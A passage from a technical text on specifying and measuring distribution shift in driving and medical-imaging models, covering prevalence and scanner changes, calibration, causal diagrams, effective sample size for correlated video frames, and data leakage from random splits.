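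*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a similar weighting for selecting images. A condition's weight increases with its severity, its frequency and the risk that people will trust the system too much under that condition, and decreases with how easily the system can handle it. In a trial on 1,000 street images, Hüger scored each image by adding up the weights of its conditions and selected the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5% showed a "critical failure", compared with 34% of 200 images chosen at random.

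Most of that improvement follows from the definition of a critical failure, which required both that the detector miss a pedestrian in the image and that at least one risky condition apply. No risky condition applied to 634 of the 1,000 images, so a random selection could reach a critical-failure rate of only about 37%. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random selection, so almost any image with a pedestrian would have revealed a failure.

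The trial is more informative about what a ranking can leave out. Only 2 of the 1,000 images were taken at night and 3 had glare, and the top 200 included both night images but none with glare. Glare had a weight of only 0.11, so an image with only a more common condition, such as small or distant pedestrians (0.15), ranked above one with only glare. Adding the weights assumes that the conditions do not interact. The trial identified crowds by counting the people its detector found, so the share of images labelled as crowded (2.6%) is probably too low.

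Setting a minimum number of tests for each condition keeps rare conditions from being left out. Pairwise testing is a way to do this with few tests. It chooses combinations so that every pair of levels from different factors occurs at least once. For the five factors in the driving study, 12 environments are enough to include every pair, such as urban with night and snow with animals. One of the 12 has to pair summer with snow, so in practice the developer would drop that pair. Pairwise testing can miss a failure that requires three particular conditions, and it doesn't account for how often conditions occur, so it should supplement the ranking.

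Hüger also recommends reporting a result with a warning wherever a risky condition has too few examples. For combinations of conditions, the warning can include how much time a fleet will spend in untested ones. If they fill 3% of operating hours, a fleet that operates for 3,000 hours a year will spend 90 hours in them.

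## Specifying shifts between hospitals, scanners and patients

Two hospitals can run the same model on the same day but give it different data. These differences are in one respect easier to specify than those on the road, because an image file usually stores the scanner model and settings, whereas few driving recordings include the visibility in metres. Outcomes are harder to obtain in medicine. If a car's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian is wrong, its sensors often provide a better measurement a second later. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and patients whose scans the model classifies as normal may never have a biopsy.

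### Five differences to record

The last column of this table is a rule of thumb for what to check first.

| Difference | What to record | What usually moves |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and image processing | Manufacturer, model, software version, reconstruction setting | Mean and variance of brightness; correlation between neighbouring pixels |
| Patient mix | Age, sex, route to the scan (outpatient, ward or emergency) | Means; type, if one site treats a group that the other does not |
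| Disease frequency | Share of patients with the disease, by route and severity | One proportion, which fixes both mean and variance |
| Labelling rules | Who labels, from what evidence, and how certain they must be | Share of positive labels; relation between image and label |
| Who gets measured, and when | Share of patients given each test; hours between tests | Type, because the mixture of sick and healthy patients changes |

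The first row could be longer. *RadEdit* (2023) lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the things that vary with the scanner or imaging protocol.

An early comparison of three American hospital systems contains most of these differences. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The average patient was 46.9 years old at NIH and 63.2 at Mount Sinai, but the standard deviations were almost identical, at 16.6 and 16.5 years, so a specification of the age shift should mainly record the change in the mean.

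Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images. The standard deviations, 0.11 and 0.47, add no information because a yes/no variable with mean p has variance p(1 − p).

These differences are also correlated. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A specification can therefore use one variable, how patients came to be scanned, to describe part of the change in equipment, age and disease frequency.

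### Disease frequency and predictive value

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Its positive predictive value is the share of people testing positive who have the disease. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, like the scan sign in the earlier label-shift example, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

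| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8.3% |

Nothing about the test has changed, but at the second hospital 11 out of 12 alarms are false. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

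The last factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 11. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can use this to correct a model's probabilities, as long as the disease looks the same at both sites.

The AUC would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on how many patients have the disease.

At a threshold that found 95% of pneumonia cases, Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai model had a positive predictive value of 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. Its specificity also fell, from 43% to 17.5%, but most of the drop in predictive value came from the lower prevalence of pneumonia at NIH. If specificity had stayed at 43%, the predictive value there would still have been only about 2%. Zech and colleagues also chose the threshold separately on each test set, which requires labels that a new hospital doesn't yet have. If a hospital kept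 the old threshold, sensitivity might change as well.

Sensitivity can change even on the same scanner if the cases differ in severity. Suppose a test finds 98% of advanced tumours and 70% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 90% where 71% of tumours are advanced, but 77% in a screening programme where 25% are. The table therefore lists disease frequency by severity among the details to specify.

### Whether the probabilities still hold

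A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability have the disease. A model calibrated at the first hospital above would give every flagged patient a probability of 50%, but at the second hospital only 8.3% of flagged patients have the disease.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight datasets to compare ways of keeping probabilities calibrated. Four of the datasets are medical:

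| Images | Training source | Shifted test data | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | One scanner model | Five other scanner models, and another image type from the first | Scanner |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | 25,000 images from MIMIC-CXR | Scanner, prevalence, population |
| Retinal photographs | EyePACS | 1,744 images from Messidor and 3,662 from Aptos | Scanner, prevalence, population |
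| Tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals | Staining |

One of the simplest corrections they tested is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The constant comes from held-out data similar to the training data. Temperature scaling worked better on shifted data when the researchers added texture photographs unrelated to the task to the held-out set and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to any class. They added about one photograph for every ten held-out examples.

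This often made calibration worse on data from the original source. A specification should therefore limit calibration error at both the old site and the new one. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift. Averages of several models were too, but adding the texture photographs often harmed them.

The chest X-ray and retinal tests change three things at once, so their results can't show which of the three a correction handles. Temperature scaling can't handle a change in prevalence on its own. If a two-class model gives a patient a probability of 50%, its two raw scores are equal, and dividing both by the same constant keeps them equal, so the patient in the example would still get 50% instead of 8.3%.

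### What a new scanner changes

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a change of scanner as a change in the function f in

x = f(z)

where z is the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and x is the image. How much harm the change does depends on the form of f.

The easiest case is a linear change in brightness, x′ = ax + b. Standardising an image means subtracting its mean μ from each pixel and dividing by its standard deviation σ. If a is positive, the new image has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ, so

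(x′ − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

and the scanner's effect disappears. For example, let a = 2 and b = 20. A pixel with brightness 60, in an image with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, becomes 140 in an image with mean 120 and standard deviation 20. Its standardised value is 1 in both.

If a is negative, standardising leaves the image reversed. This happened at Mount Sinai, whose archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with air in white instead of black. Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

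Sharpness is harder to specify. Scanners such as CT machines compute an image from raw measurements, and the operator can choose a sharper or smoother reconstruction. Suppose the brightness variance of a sharp image is 100, of which 75 comes from broad structures and 25 from fine texture that varies independently from pixel to pixel. If a smoother setting in effect averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, the broad structures barely change, but the standard deviation of the texture halves, so its variance falls from 25 to 6.25.

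| | Sharp | Smooth | Smooth, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 100 | 81 | 1 |
| Share of variance from fine texture | 25% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Standardising a smooth image amplifies texture and broad structures equally, so it restores the total variance but not the balance between them. If both components are normally distributed, the standardised sharp and smooth images have the same mean, variance and distribution type, but a model that relies on texture would receive very different inputs. The specification should therefore name the reconstruction setting and include a measure of sharpness, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

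Standardising can also erase real differences between patients, such as denser breasts that make one hospital's mammograms brighter.

### Tumour slides from a new hospital

In pathology, laboratories stain tissue before they scan it, and the colours vary between laboratories. Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour dataset in WILDS, tests this kind of shift. Koh and colleagues cut 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, into about 450,000 small patches. A model must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained models on patches from three hospitals, used a fourth hospital to choose when to stop training, and tested on the fifth.

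Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. When the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the loss came from the shift rather than from harder tissue. Three training methods designed to use data from several hospitals did no better than ordinary training, with accuracies of 59.5% to 68.4% at the fifth hospital.

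These results from 2020 remain a useful warning, but Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because it was the most visually distinctive, so 70.3% is not an estimate for a typical new hospital. The fifth hospital's 85,054 patches also come from only ten slides. Accuracy on them had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A hospital that tests one trained model therefore can't tell whether its accuracy is typical of models trained the same way.

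The dataset also leaves out prevalence, since half the patches in every part contain tumour. If a model had 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and 1% of the patches on a real slide contained tumour, only 2.3% of the patches it flagged would contain tumour.

### When a model recognises the hospital

Differences between sites can also raise a score when the test set pools those sites. Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia model on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on a test set pooled from the two sites, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. On images from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

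The pooled score was higher than the score for either hospital alone because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would have an AUC of 0.861. The model could learn something similar because the hospital can be identified from the images. A separate network did this correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

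To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the positive cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC on both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
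| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled scores rise steeply with the imbalance, while the Indiana scores seem to fall. The fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap. The gap between the last two columns is significant in every row except the first.

Testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and 41.1% of the ward X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. A specification should therefore give disease frequency for each scanner, and anyone reporting scores should separate them by site.

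For the models trained at a single hospital, each hospital's own model serves as the comparison for the other's:

| Tested at | Trained at NIH | Trained at Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 |

The Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 when it moved to NIH, but a model trained at NIH did only 0.033 better there, so much of the drop came from the NIH images being harder to classify. The NIH model lost only 0.055 when it moved to Mount Sinai, yet it ended up 0.107 behind the local model. (It had also trained on far fewer pneumonia cases, which may explain part of that difference.)

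### Labelling rules

Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals came from how the images were labelled. Software labelled the Mount Sinai and NIH images from radiologists' written reports, while people labelled the Indiana images. Mount Sinai images counted as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. The published percentages don't show how much of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% would remain under a single rule.

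Stricter labels can also change how well a method scores. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* repeats the same experiments on a public dataset from Guangzhou and on images from a hospital in Hainan, where doctors combined X-rays with clinical findings and tests for the pathogen. One network's average F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.19 lower on the Hainan images, and its F1 score for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. The paper concludes that the good results on public data are spurious, but the comparison does not establish this because the hospital and the patients changed along with the labels.

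To isolate the effect of the labelling rules, both teams can label the same few hundred images. If one team marks 20% of them as positive and the other 12%, the difference can't come from the patients or the scanner.

### Who gets measured, and when

Hospital records contain only what somebody decided to measure. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls this process of observation "clinical presence". It covers which tests a patient has and the time between them. When clinical presence changes, the records change even if the patients stay the same.

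A blood test might average 1.2 in the 80% of patients who are fairly well and 4.0 in the 20% who are very ill, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. One hospital might test everyone, while another tests all the very ill patients but only a quarter of the rest.

| | Everyone tested | Selective testing |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill patients among those tested | 20% | 50% |
| Mean result | 1.8 | 2.6 |
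| Standard deviation | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Shape | One large peak and one small | Two equal peaks |

(The figures are invented.) The mean, variance and type all differ, although the two hospitals treat identical patients. Someone who compared only the recorded results would conclude that the second hospital's patients were sicker. Comparing the share of patients tested at each hospital would reveal the mistake.

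Jeanselme and colleagues looked for this kind of shift within one Boston hospital, using intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III dataset. They focused on the "weekend effect", the finding that patients admitted at weekends fare worse. Their models predicted survival from 21 laboratory tests during the first 24 hours. Among patients who later did well, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests than those admitted on weekdays.

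The researchers trained one model on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on the same group of weekend patients. Neither model had an easier test, which avoids the problem with comparing two hospitals' scores. They scored the models using the C-index, roughly the probability that a model correctly ranks which of two patients will die sooner. For each of seven ways of handling the timing of tests, they calculated the difference between the two models' scores.

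The average difference ranged from 0.011 to 0.020, with standard deviations of about 0.01. The paper's own method, which also learns to predict the timing and type of the next test, tied for first with a simpler method that takes the timing as an input. The paper concludes that ignoring clinical presence makes models transfer less well. The evidence for this is weak, because the method that ignored timing had a difference of 0.016, while one of the methods that used it had 0.020.

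Comparing weekends with weekdays is also an imperfect experiment. The building and the laboratory stay the same, but people who need intensive care on a Sunday may be sicker than those who arrive on a Tuesday, when planned operations take place. The small differences are also weak evidence about a move to another hospital, where testing habits may differ far more. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a study of eICU, an intensive-care dataset covering many hospitals, in which several leading methods for handling shifts failed to improve predictions of death across hospitals.

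### Separating the causes with a diagram

A causal diagram makes it easier to state which of these differences a specification describes. Castro and colleagues use four variables: the anatomy Z, the image X, the label Y and the site D. An arrow runs from anatomy to image because the image is an imperfect measurement of the body. The label's position in the diagram depends on where the label comes from.

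Their test is to imagine editing the image. A biopsy result would stay the same, so the arrows run from disease to anatomy to image. An outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour would change with the image, so the arrow runs from image to label. The two cases give different factorisations:

Biopsy: P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z)

Outline: P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X)

Each difference between sites is an arrow from D into one of these factors. The last column below lists the evidence that would isolate each one.

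| Type of shift | What changes | Evidence that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Confirmed diagnoses for a random sample at each site |
| Manifestation (how the disease shows in the body) | P(Z\|Y) | Confirmed cases from both sites, scanned on the same machine |
| Population | P(Z) | Patients from both sites, scanned on the same machine |
| Acquisition | P(X\|Z) | The same patients, scanned on both machines |
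| Annotation | P(Y\|X) | The same images, labelled by both teams |

Several shifts can occur at once. In one of Castro and colleagues' examples, researchers train a model on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, and hospitals then use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The image quality changes (acquisition shift), and so do brain sizes and tumour types (population shift). Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to place in a causal diagram, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

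The diagram's arrows record what its author believes about the two sites, rather than being learned from data. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that the corresponding factor is the same at both, which a colleague at the other hospital can dispute. Abdelsamea and colleagues say that researchers still don't know when they can reliably identify stable causal mechanisms across hospitals if imaging protocols, labelling practices and disease distributions all change together. They also warn that forcing a model to ignore every difference between sites may suppress variation that matters for diagnosis.

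### What cannot be told apart

Suppose a hospital installs the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it flags 18% of patients, the expected rate at a prevalence of 10%. The test would also flag 18% at a prevalence of 1% if a new scanner had lowered its specificity to 83%. Half the alarms are correct in the first case, but only one in 20 in the second. The hospital can't tell the two cases apart from the number of alarms, but it probably could by getting confirmed diagnoses for 20 flagged patients, since about ten would have the disease in the first case and about one in the second.

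Software can identify shifts using more information than the number of alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) estimate the new prevalence from a model's output probabilities, resample the old data to match it, and check whether the images still differ. If they do, the scanner or the patients must have changed too; otherwise, the method reports a prevalence shift. With 500 new images, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts. With 1,000, it identified 85% of cases with both kinds of shift.

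The same paper shows why a hospital should monitor the images as well as the outputs. In 250 mammogram examinations, checking the outputs alone detected 25% of scanner changes, while most checks based on image features detected at least 80%. For chest X-rays, checking the outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women.

These shifts come from resampled public datasets, so shifts in a real hospital may be messier. The paper also acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a change of scanner from a change of patients. The method can't detect a new labelling rule either, since this is a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged.

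To separate scanner from patients, the best evidence is a group of people scanned on both machines. Suppose average brightness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15, and between repeat scans of one patient with a standard deviation of 3. With 20 people scanned on both machines, the estimated difference between the machines has a standard error of

√(3² + 3²) / √20 = 0.95

With 20 different people on each machine, the standard error is 4.8. Matching the precision of the paired scans would take 520 people per machine, and the result would still include any real difference between the two groups. For X-rays and CT, the extra radiation makes repeat scans hard to justify. A hospital can instead scan a phantom, an object with known properties, but this shows only how the machines image a phantom, not a living patient.

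### Patients and images that datasets leave out

Researchers usually clean a medical dataset before they publish or use it, and each exclusion is a small benchmark shift. Castro and colleagues treat the removal of noisy or low-contrast scans as equivalent to an acquisition shift, because the remaining images look as if they came from better equipment. Selection can also depend on the disease. If doctors biopsy only suspicious-looking skin lesions, a dataset with biopsy labels contains few harmless-looking ones.

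Jeanselme and colleagues kept 31,692 of the 38,597 patients in MIMIC-III, including only adults who survived the first 24 hours and had all of the 21 tests. Zech and colleagues removed side views of the chest, which reduced the Indiana collection from 7,470 images to 3,807. In their 2024 paper, Roschewitz and colleagues dropped mammogram examinations that did not contain exactly four images. These exclusions are reasonable for a study, but a system in service will have to handle patients who die within 24 hours and examinations with three or five images.

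The specification should list unreadable images separately, because they can greatly change the result. Suppose an eye-screening programme has 1,000 patients. The camera produces readable photographs of 900, of whom 90 have the disease, and the model finds 81 of those 90. The photographs of the other 100 patients are too blurred to use. Many of these patients are older people with cataracts, and 20 of the 100 have the disease.

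| What happens to unreadable images | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the dataset | 81 of 90 | 90% |
| Patient sent home | 81 of 110 | 74% |
| Patient referred to a specialist, who finds every case | 101 of 110 | 92% |

The last policy finds the most cases but sends 100 extra people to a specialist. A published sensitivity of 90% would fit either of the other outcomes.

To fill in this line, a hospital can keep every attempted image for a month, including those that technicians would normally delete and retake. It should record the scanner, the reason for each failure, the number of attempts and what happened to the patient afterwards. The most important information is the final diagnosis, which will also take the longest to arrive.

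## Allowing for dependence between successive observations

Successive video frames, like successive readings from one patient, contain less information than the same number of independent observations. How much less depends on why the frames or readings resemble one another.

### Where the dependence comes from

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two sources of dependence. In the first, each value develops from earlier ones, as the weather does. Visibility at 8:01 is close to visibility at 8:00, so consecutive video frames have nearly the same contrast. In the second, observations share a background that nobody observes directly. If sensors on one person indicate eating, it is probably lunchtime, so a stranger elsewhere is more likely to be eating too. Observations from two cars in the same storm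 are related in the same way. Repeated readings from one patient usually have both kinds of dependence, because each reading starts from the previous level and all of them reflect the same body.

The first kind of dependence weakens as the gap between observations grows, while the second lasts as long as the observations share a background. Each kind has its own formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would estimate a mean as precisely as the correlated ones do.

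### What an hour of video is worth

Let σ² be the variance of one observation and ρ(k) the correlation between observations k steps apart. In a long recording, the average of N observations has a variance of about

(σ²/N) × [1 + 2ρ(1) + 2ρ(2) + 2ρ(3) + …]

If consecutive observations have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step, then ρ(k) = ρᵏ and the bracket adds up to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Dividing N by the bracket gives

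effective sample size = N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

An hour of video at 10 frames a second has 36,000 frames. If the correlation between successive frames is ρ = 0.99, they estimate the mean only as precisely as 36,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 181, independent observations, which is one every 20 seconds. A 95% confidence interval that treated all 36,000 frames as independent would be about 14 times too narrow and would contain the true mean only about 11% of the time.

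A faster camera doesn't increase the effective sample size. At 30 frames a second it records 108,000 frames, but consecutive frames are closer together in time, so ρ rises to 0.9967 and the effective sample size is still 181.

Measurement noise can badly distort the result. Suppose a tenth of the variance in those 36,000 readings is random sensor noise. The correlation between consecutive readings falls to 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 2,075. Summing the correlations over all gaps gives about 201, because the noise does not shorten the slow changes in the weather. It is therefore safer to measure the correlation at gaps of several seconds and minutes as well.

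The effective sample size also depends on what the engineer wants to estimate. For the variance of a normally distributed series of this kind, ρ² replaces ρ in the formula, and the noise-free hour is equivalent to 362 independent observations instead of 181.

### Many drives, but only one fog episode

For a collection of separate drives, the important quantity is the within-group correlation r. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. If each drive has m frames and there are N frames in all,

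effective sample size = N/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With 100 drives of 1,000 frames and r = 0.3, the effective sample size is 100,000/300.7, or about 333. Keeping only 100 frames from each drive would lower it to 326, while recording another 100 drives would double it to 665. Even a small correlation matters in large groups. With r = 0.01 and 1,000 observations per group, the standard error is 3.3 times what it would be for independent data.

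The formula with ρ suits a single continuous recording that lasts much longer than the correlation. The formula with r suits a set of separate recordings. It is usually the right one for a shift specification, because the weather, the road or the patient tends to stay the same throughout a recording. It also works when the correlation fades within a drive, if r is the average over all pairs of frames. In a 1,000-frame drive with ρ = 0.99, fading correlation alone gives an average of 0.18, and anything that all the frames share raises it. An engineer who is unsure of both ρ and r can average the frames in each drive and treat the 100 averages as the data.

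If the hour of video comes from one foggy morning, its 181 effective observations describe only that morning. Suppose average visibility varies between foggy mornings with a standard deviation of 60 metres. Using one morning to estimate average visibility in the winter's fog then gives a typical error of about 60 metres, however long the camera runs. Under the formula for groups, a single drive of any length likewise counts as at most 1/r effective observations, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. Estimating r requires at least two drives because it depends on how much drives differ.

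### Why a short recording understates variance

The usual estimate of variance from n observations is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)

It measures distances from the recording's own average, x̄, because the true mean μ is unknown. The two kinds of distance are related by

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². The second has an expected value of n times the variance of x̄, which is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r], where r is the average correlation between pairs of observations. Subtracting and dividing by n − 1 leaves

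E[s²] = σ²(1 − r)

Whatever the observations have in common moves x̄ along with them, so it drops out of the differences. For a camera at 10 frames a second with ρ = 0.99, the loss depends on the length of the recording:

| Length of recording | Average correlation between frames | Share of the true variance that s² finds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.56 | 44% |
| 100 seconds | 0.18 | 82% |
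| 5 minutes | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The last row is reassuring only if conditions are similar from one hour to the next. If visibility varies with a standard deviation of 30 metres within a foggy morning and 60 metres between mornings, the total variance is 30² + 60², or 4,500. Data from a single morning reflect only the within-morning variance of 900, a fifth of the total.

The same loss can make a medical model look more dependable than it is. *Non-Contact Detection of Apnea-like Breathing Cessations Using Laser Speckle Pattern Analysis* compares two ways of dividing recordings into test groups. Average accuracy was similar, at 84.9% when each group held out whole participants and 87.0% when the same participant could appear in both the training and test data. The standard deviation between groups was 11.6 points when whole participants were held out, with one unusual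 participant pulling a group down to 66.7%, but 3.0 points when participants could appear in both. Mixing each person's recordings across the groups nearly hid the variation between people, which a clinic needs to know about.

### How pooling fakes a heavy tail

Pooling can distort the distribution type even when there are plenty of data. Suppose a sensor's error has a mean of zero and a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in clear air and 3 in fog, and that half the data come from each. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2, or 5. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has an average fourth power of 3σ⁴, so the pooled average is (3 + 243)/2, or 123. The kurtosis is

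123/5² = 4.92

against 3 for any normal distribution (an excess kurtosis of 1.92 against 0). About 1.3% of the pooled errors lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution.

As with the pedestrians in dark clothes, the extreme values come from one group, here the foggy half of the data, rather than from isolated failures. The large errors come in runs, which suggests this, but a better check is to divide each error by the standard deviation of its own regime, a period of roughly constant conditions. If the kurtosis then returns to about 3, pooling the regimes produced the tail.

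The pooled kurtosis also changes with the weather. If fog supplies a tenth of the data instead of half, the kurtosis rises to 8.3, even though the sensor is the same and large errors are rarer. The specification should therefore state the standard deviation in each regime and the share of time spent in it, as for any mixture.

Sampling too few regimes can also make a continuous range look like separate categories. If visibility is around 80 metres on one foggy morning and 250 metres on another, the histogram has two peaks, which look like two kinds of fog. Data from a hundred mornings might fill the gap between the peaks.

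### Splitting by drive or patient

When developers split frames at random, near-copies of the test images end up in the training set. A model can then score well by recognising the scene or the patient. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. One practitioner interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation.

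A medical case shows the mechanism clearly. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tested a classifier that detects major depression from short segments of brain-wave recordings. With each person's segments on both sides of the split, the AUC was 0.9996. With different people on each side, it was 0.939. The researchers then trained another classifier only to recognise individuals, without showing it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of whomever it recognised. That gave a perfect AUC of 1.000 per person, so memory alone could account for the inflated score. (The 0.939 suggests that the recordings also contain some real signal of depression.)

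Leakage can also make a useless design change look like progress. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) studied a public dataset of 27,558 blood cells from only about 200 patient slides. Their detector's accuracy fell from 97.1% with a random split by cell to 95.6% with a split by slide, a difference within the variation between training runs. All eight networks they tested also did worse with the split by slide, but the networks shared a dataset, so a harder set of test slides could have lowered all their scores at once. More strikingly, a modified classifier's apparent gain of 7.0 points on images from another site shrank to 1.8 points after training with the split by slide, with a variation of 5.5 points between runs.

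A split by patient requires patient identifiers, which some public datasets have lost. Without them, *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* compared each of its 960 brain-scan test slices with every training slice, and found a training slice with a similarity of at least 0.99 for 91% of the test slices. Slices from different brains also look alike, so this does not prove that 91% share a patient with the training set, but it is a good reason to treat the model's score as an upper limit. Publications often don't say whether they split by patient. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray models, only four of sixteen publications confirmed that they had.

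For driving images, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes testing a split for leakage by deliberately adding some. Adding 10% and then 20% leakage to a clean split raised every performance measure substantially. If the added leakage raises scores by 5% or less, the split probably leaked already. A model with near-perfect scores would also improve little, so a small rise is a reason to check the split but doesn't prove that it leaked.

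Even when data are split by drive, the same street can appear in both the training and test sets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of models that draw road maps from sensor data, reports that locations overlap heavily in a dataset's original split and proposes dividing the data by area. If only one long recording exists, the developer can train on the earlier part and test on the later part, leaving a gap between them. At 10 frames a second and ρ = 0.99, a one-minute gap reduces the correlation to about 0.002, although both parts still come from the same day and route.

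### Resampling in blocks and counting storms

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. It draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each. Drawing individual frames breaks up the dependence between them, so the results vary too little. A block bootstrap draws whole stretches of the recording, which keeps neighbouring frames together.

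*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) gives an example for odometry, the estimation of a vehicle's movement from its sensors. The error score has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre over 1,000 scans, with a correlation of ρ = 0.99 between successive scans. Treating the scans as independent gives an interval of ±0.06 centimetres around the average, while allowing for the correlation gives ±0.83 centimetres. The paper advises using blocks longer than the correlation length, which is about 200 scans here. A 1,000-scan track has fewer than five such blocks, too few for a reliable bootstrap, so the remedy is to record more tracks.

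With many recordings, the natural block is a whole recording, but there may be several levels to choose from. The 27,000 trials in *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) came from 4,425 runs of 704 videos showing 352 actors. Resampling videos instead of trials widened the intervals by a factor of up to 2.12. Resampling actors widened them by at most a further factor of 1.13, so the paper uses videos. Choosing the level this way is sensible as long as enough units remain. One set of intervals in *Language2Drive* (2026) is based on 19 original driving recordings, and resampling cannot add a kind of road that is missing from all 19. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) calculates intervals both by scene and by complete driving log, and flags any change for which either interval includes zero.

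The choice of which unit to treat as independent can determine whether a test is conclusive. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar car detectors that discard detections with a high uncertainty score. They tested whether a cut-off chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, keeps the share of wrong detections below a limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 outcomes on KITTI and nuScenes data, 168 were conclusive when they treated frames as independent, compared with 5 when they treated whole recordings as independent.

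A short calculation explains most of the difference. If a share α of units fail, the probability that n independent units all pass is (1 − α)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% fail requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 units with no failures. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. Even 150 may overstate the number of independent units, because some recordings come from the same longer log and share a vehicle, day and weather. However, Patel and Jung acknowledge that counting by recording discards the variation within each one, so this count probably understates the evidence somewhat.

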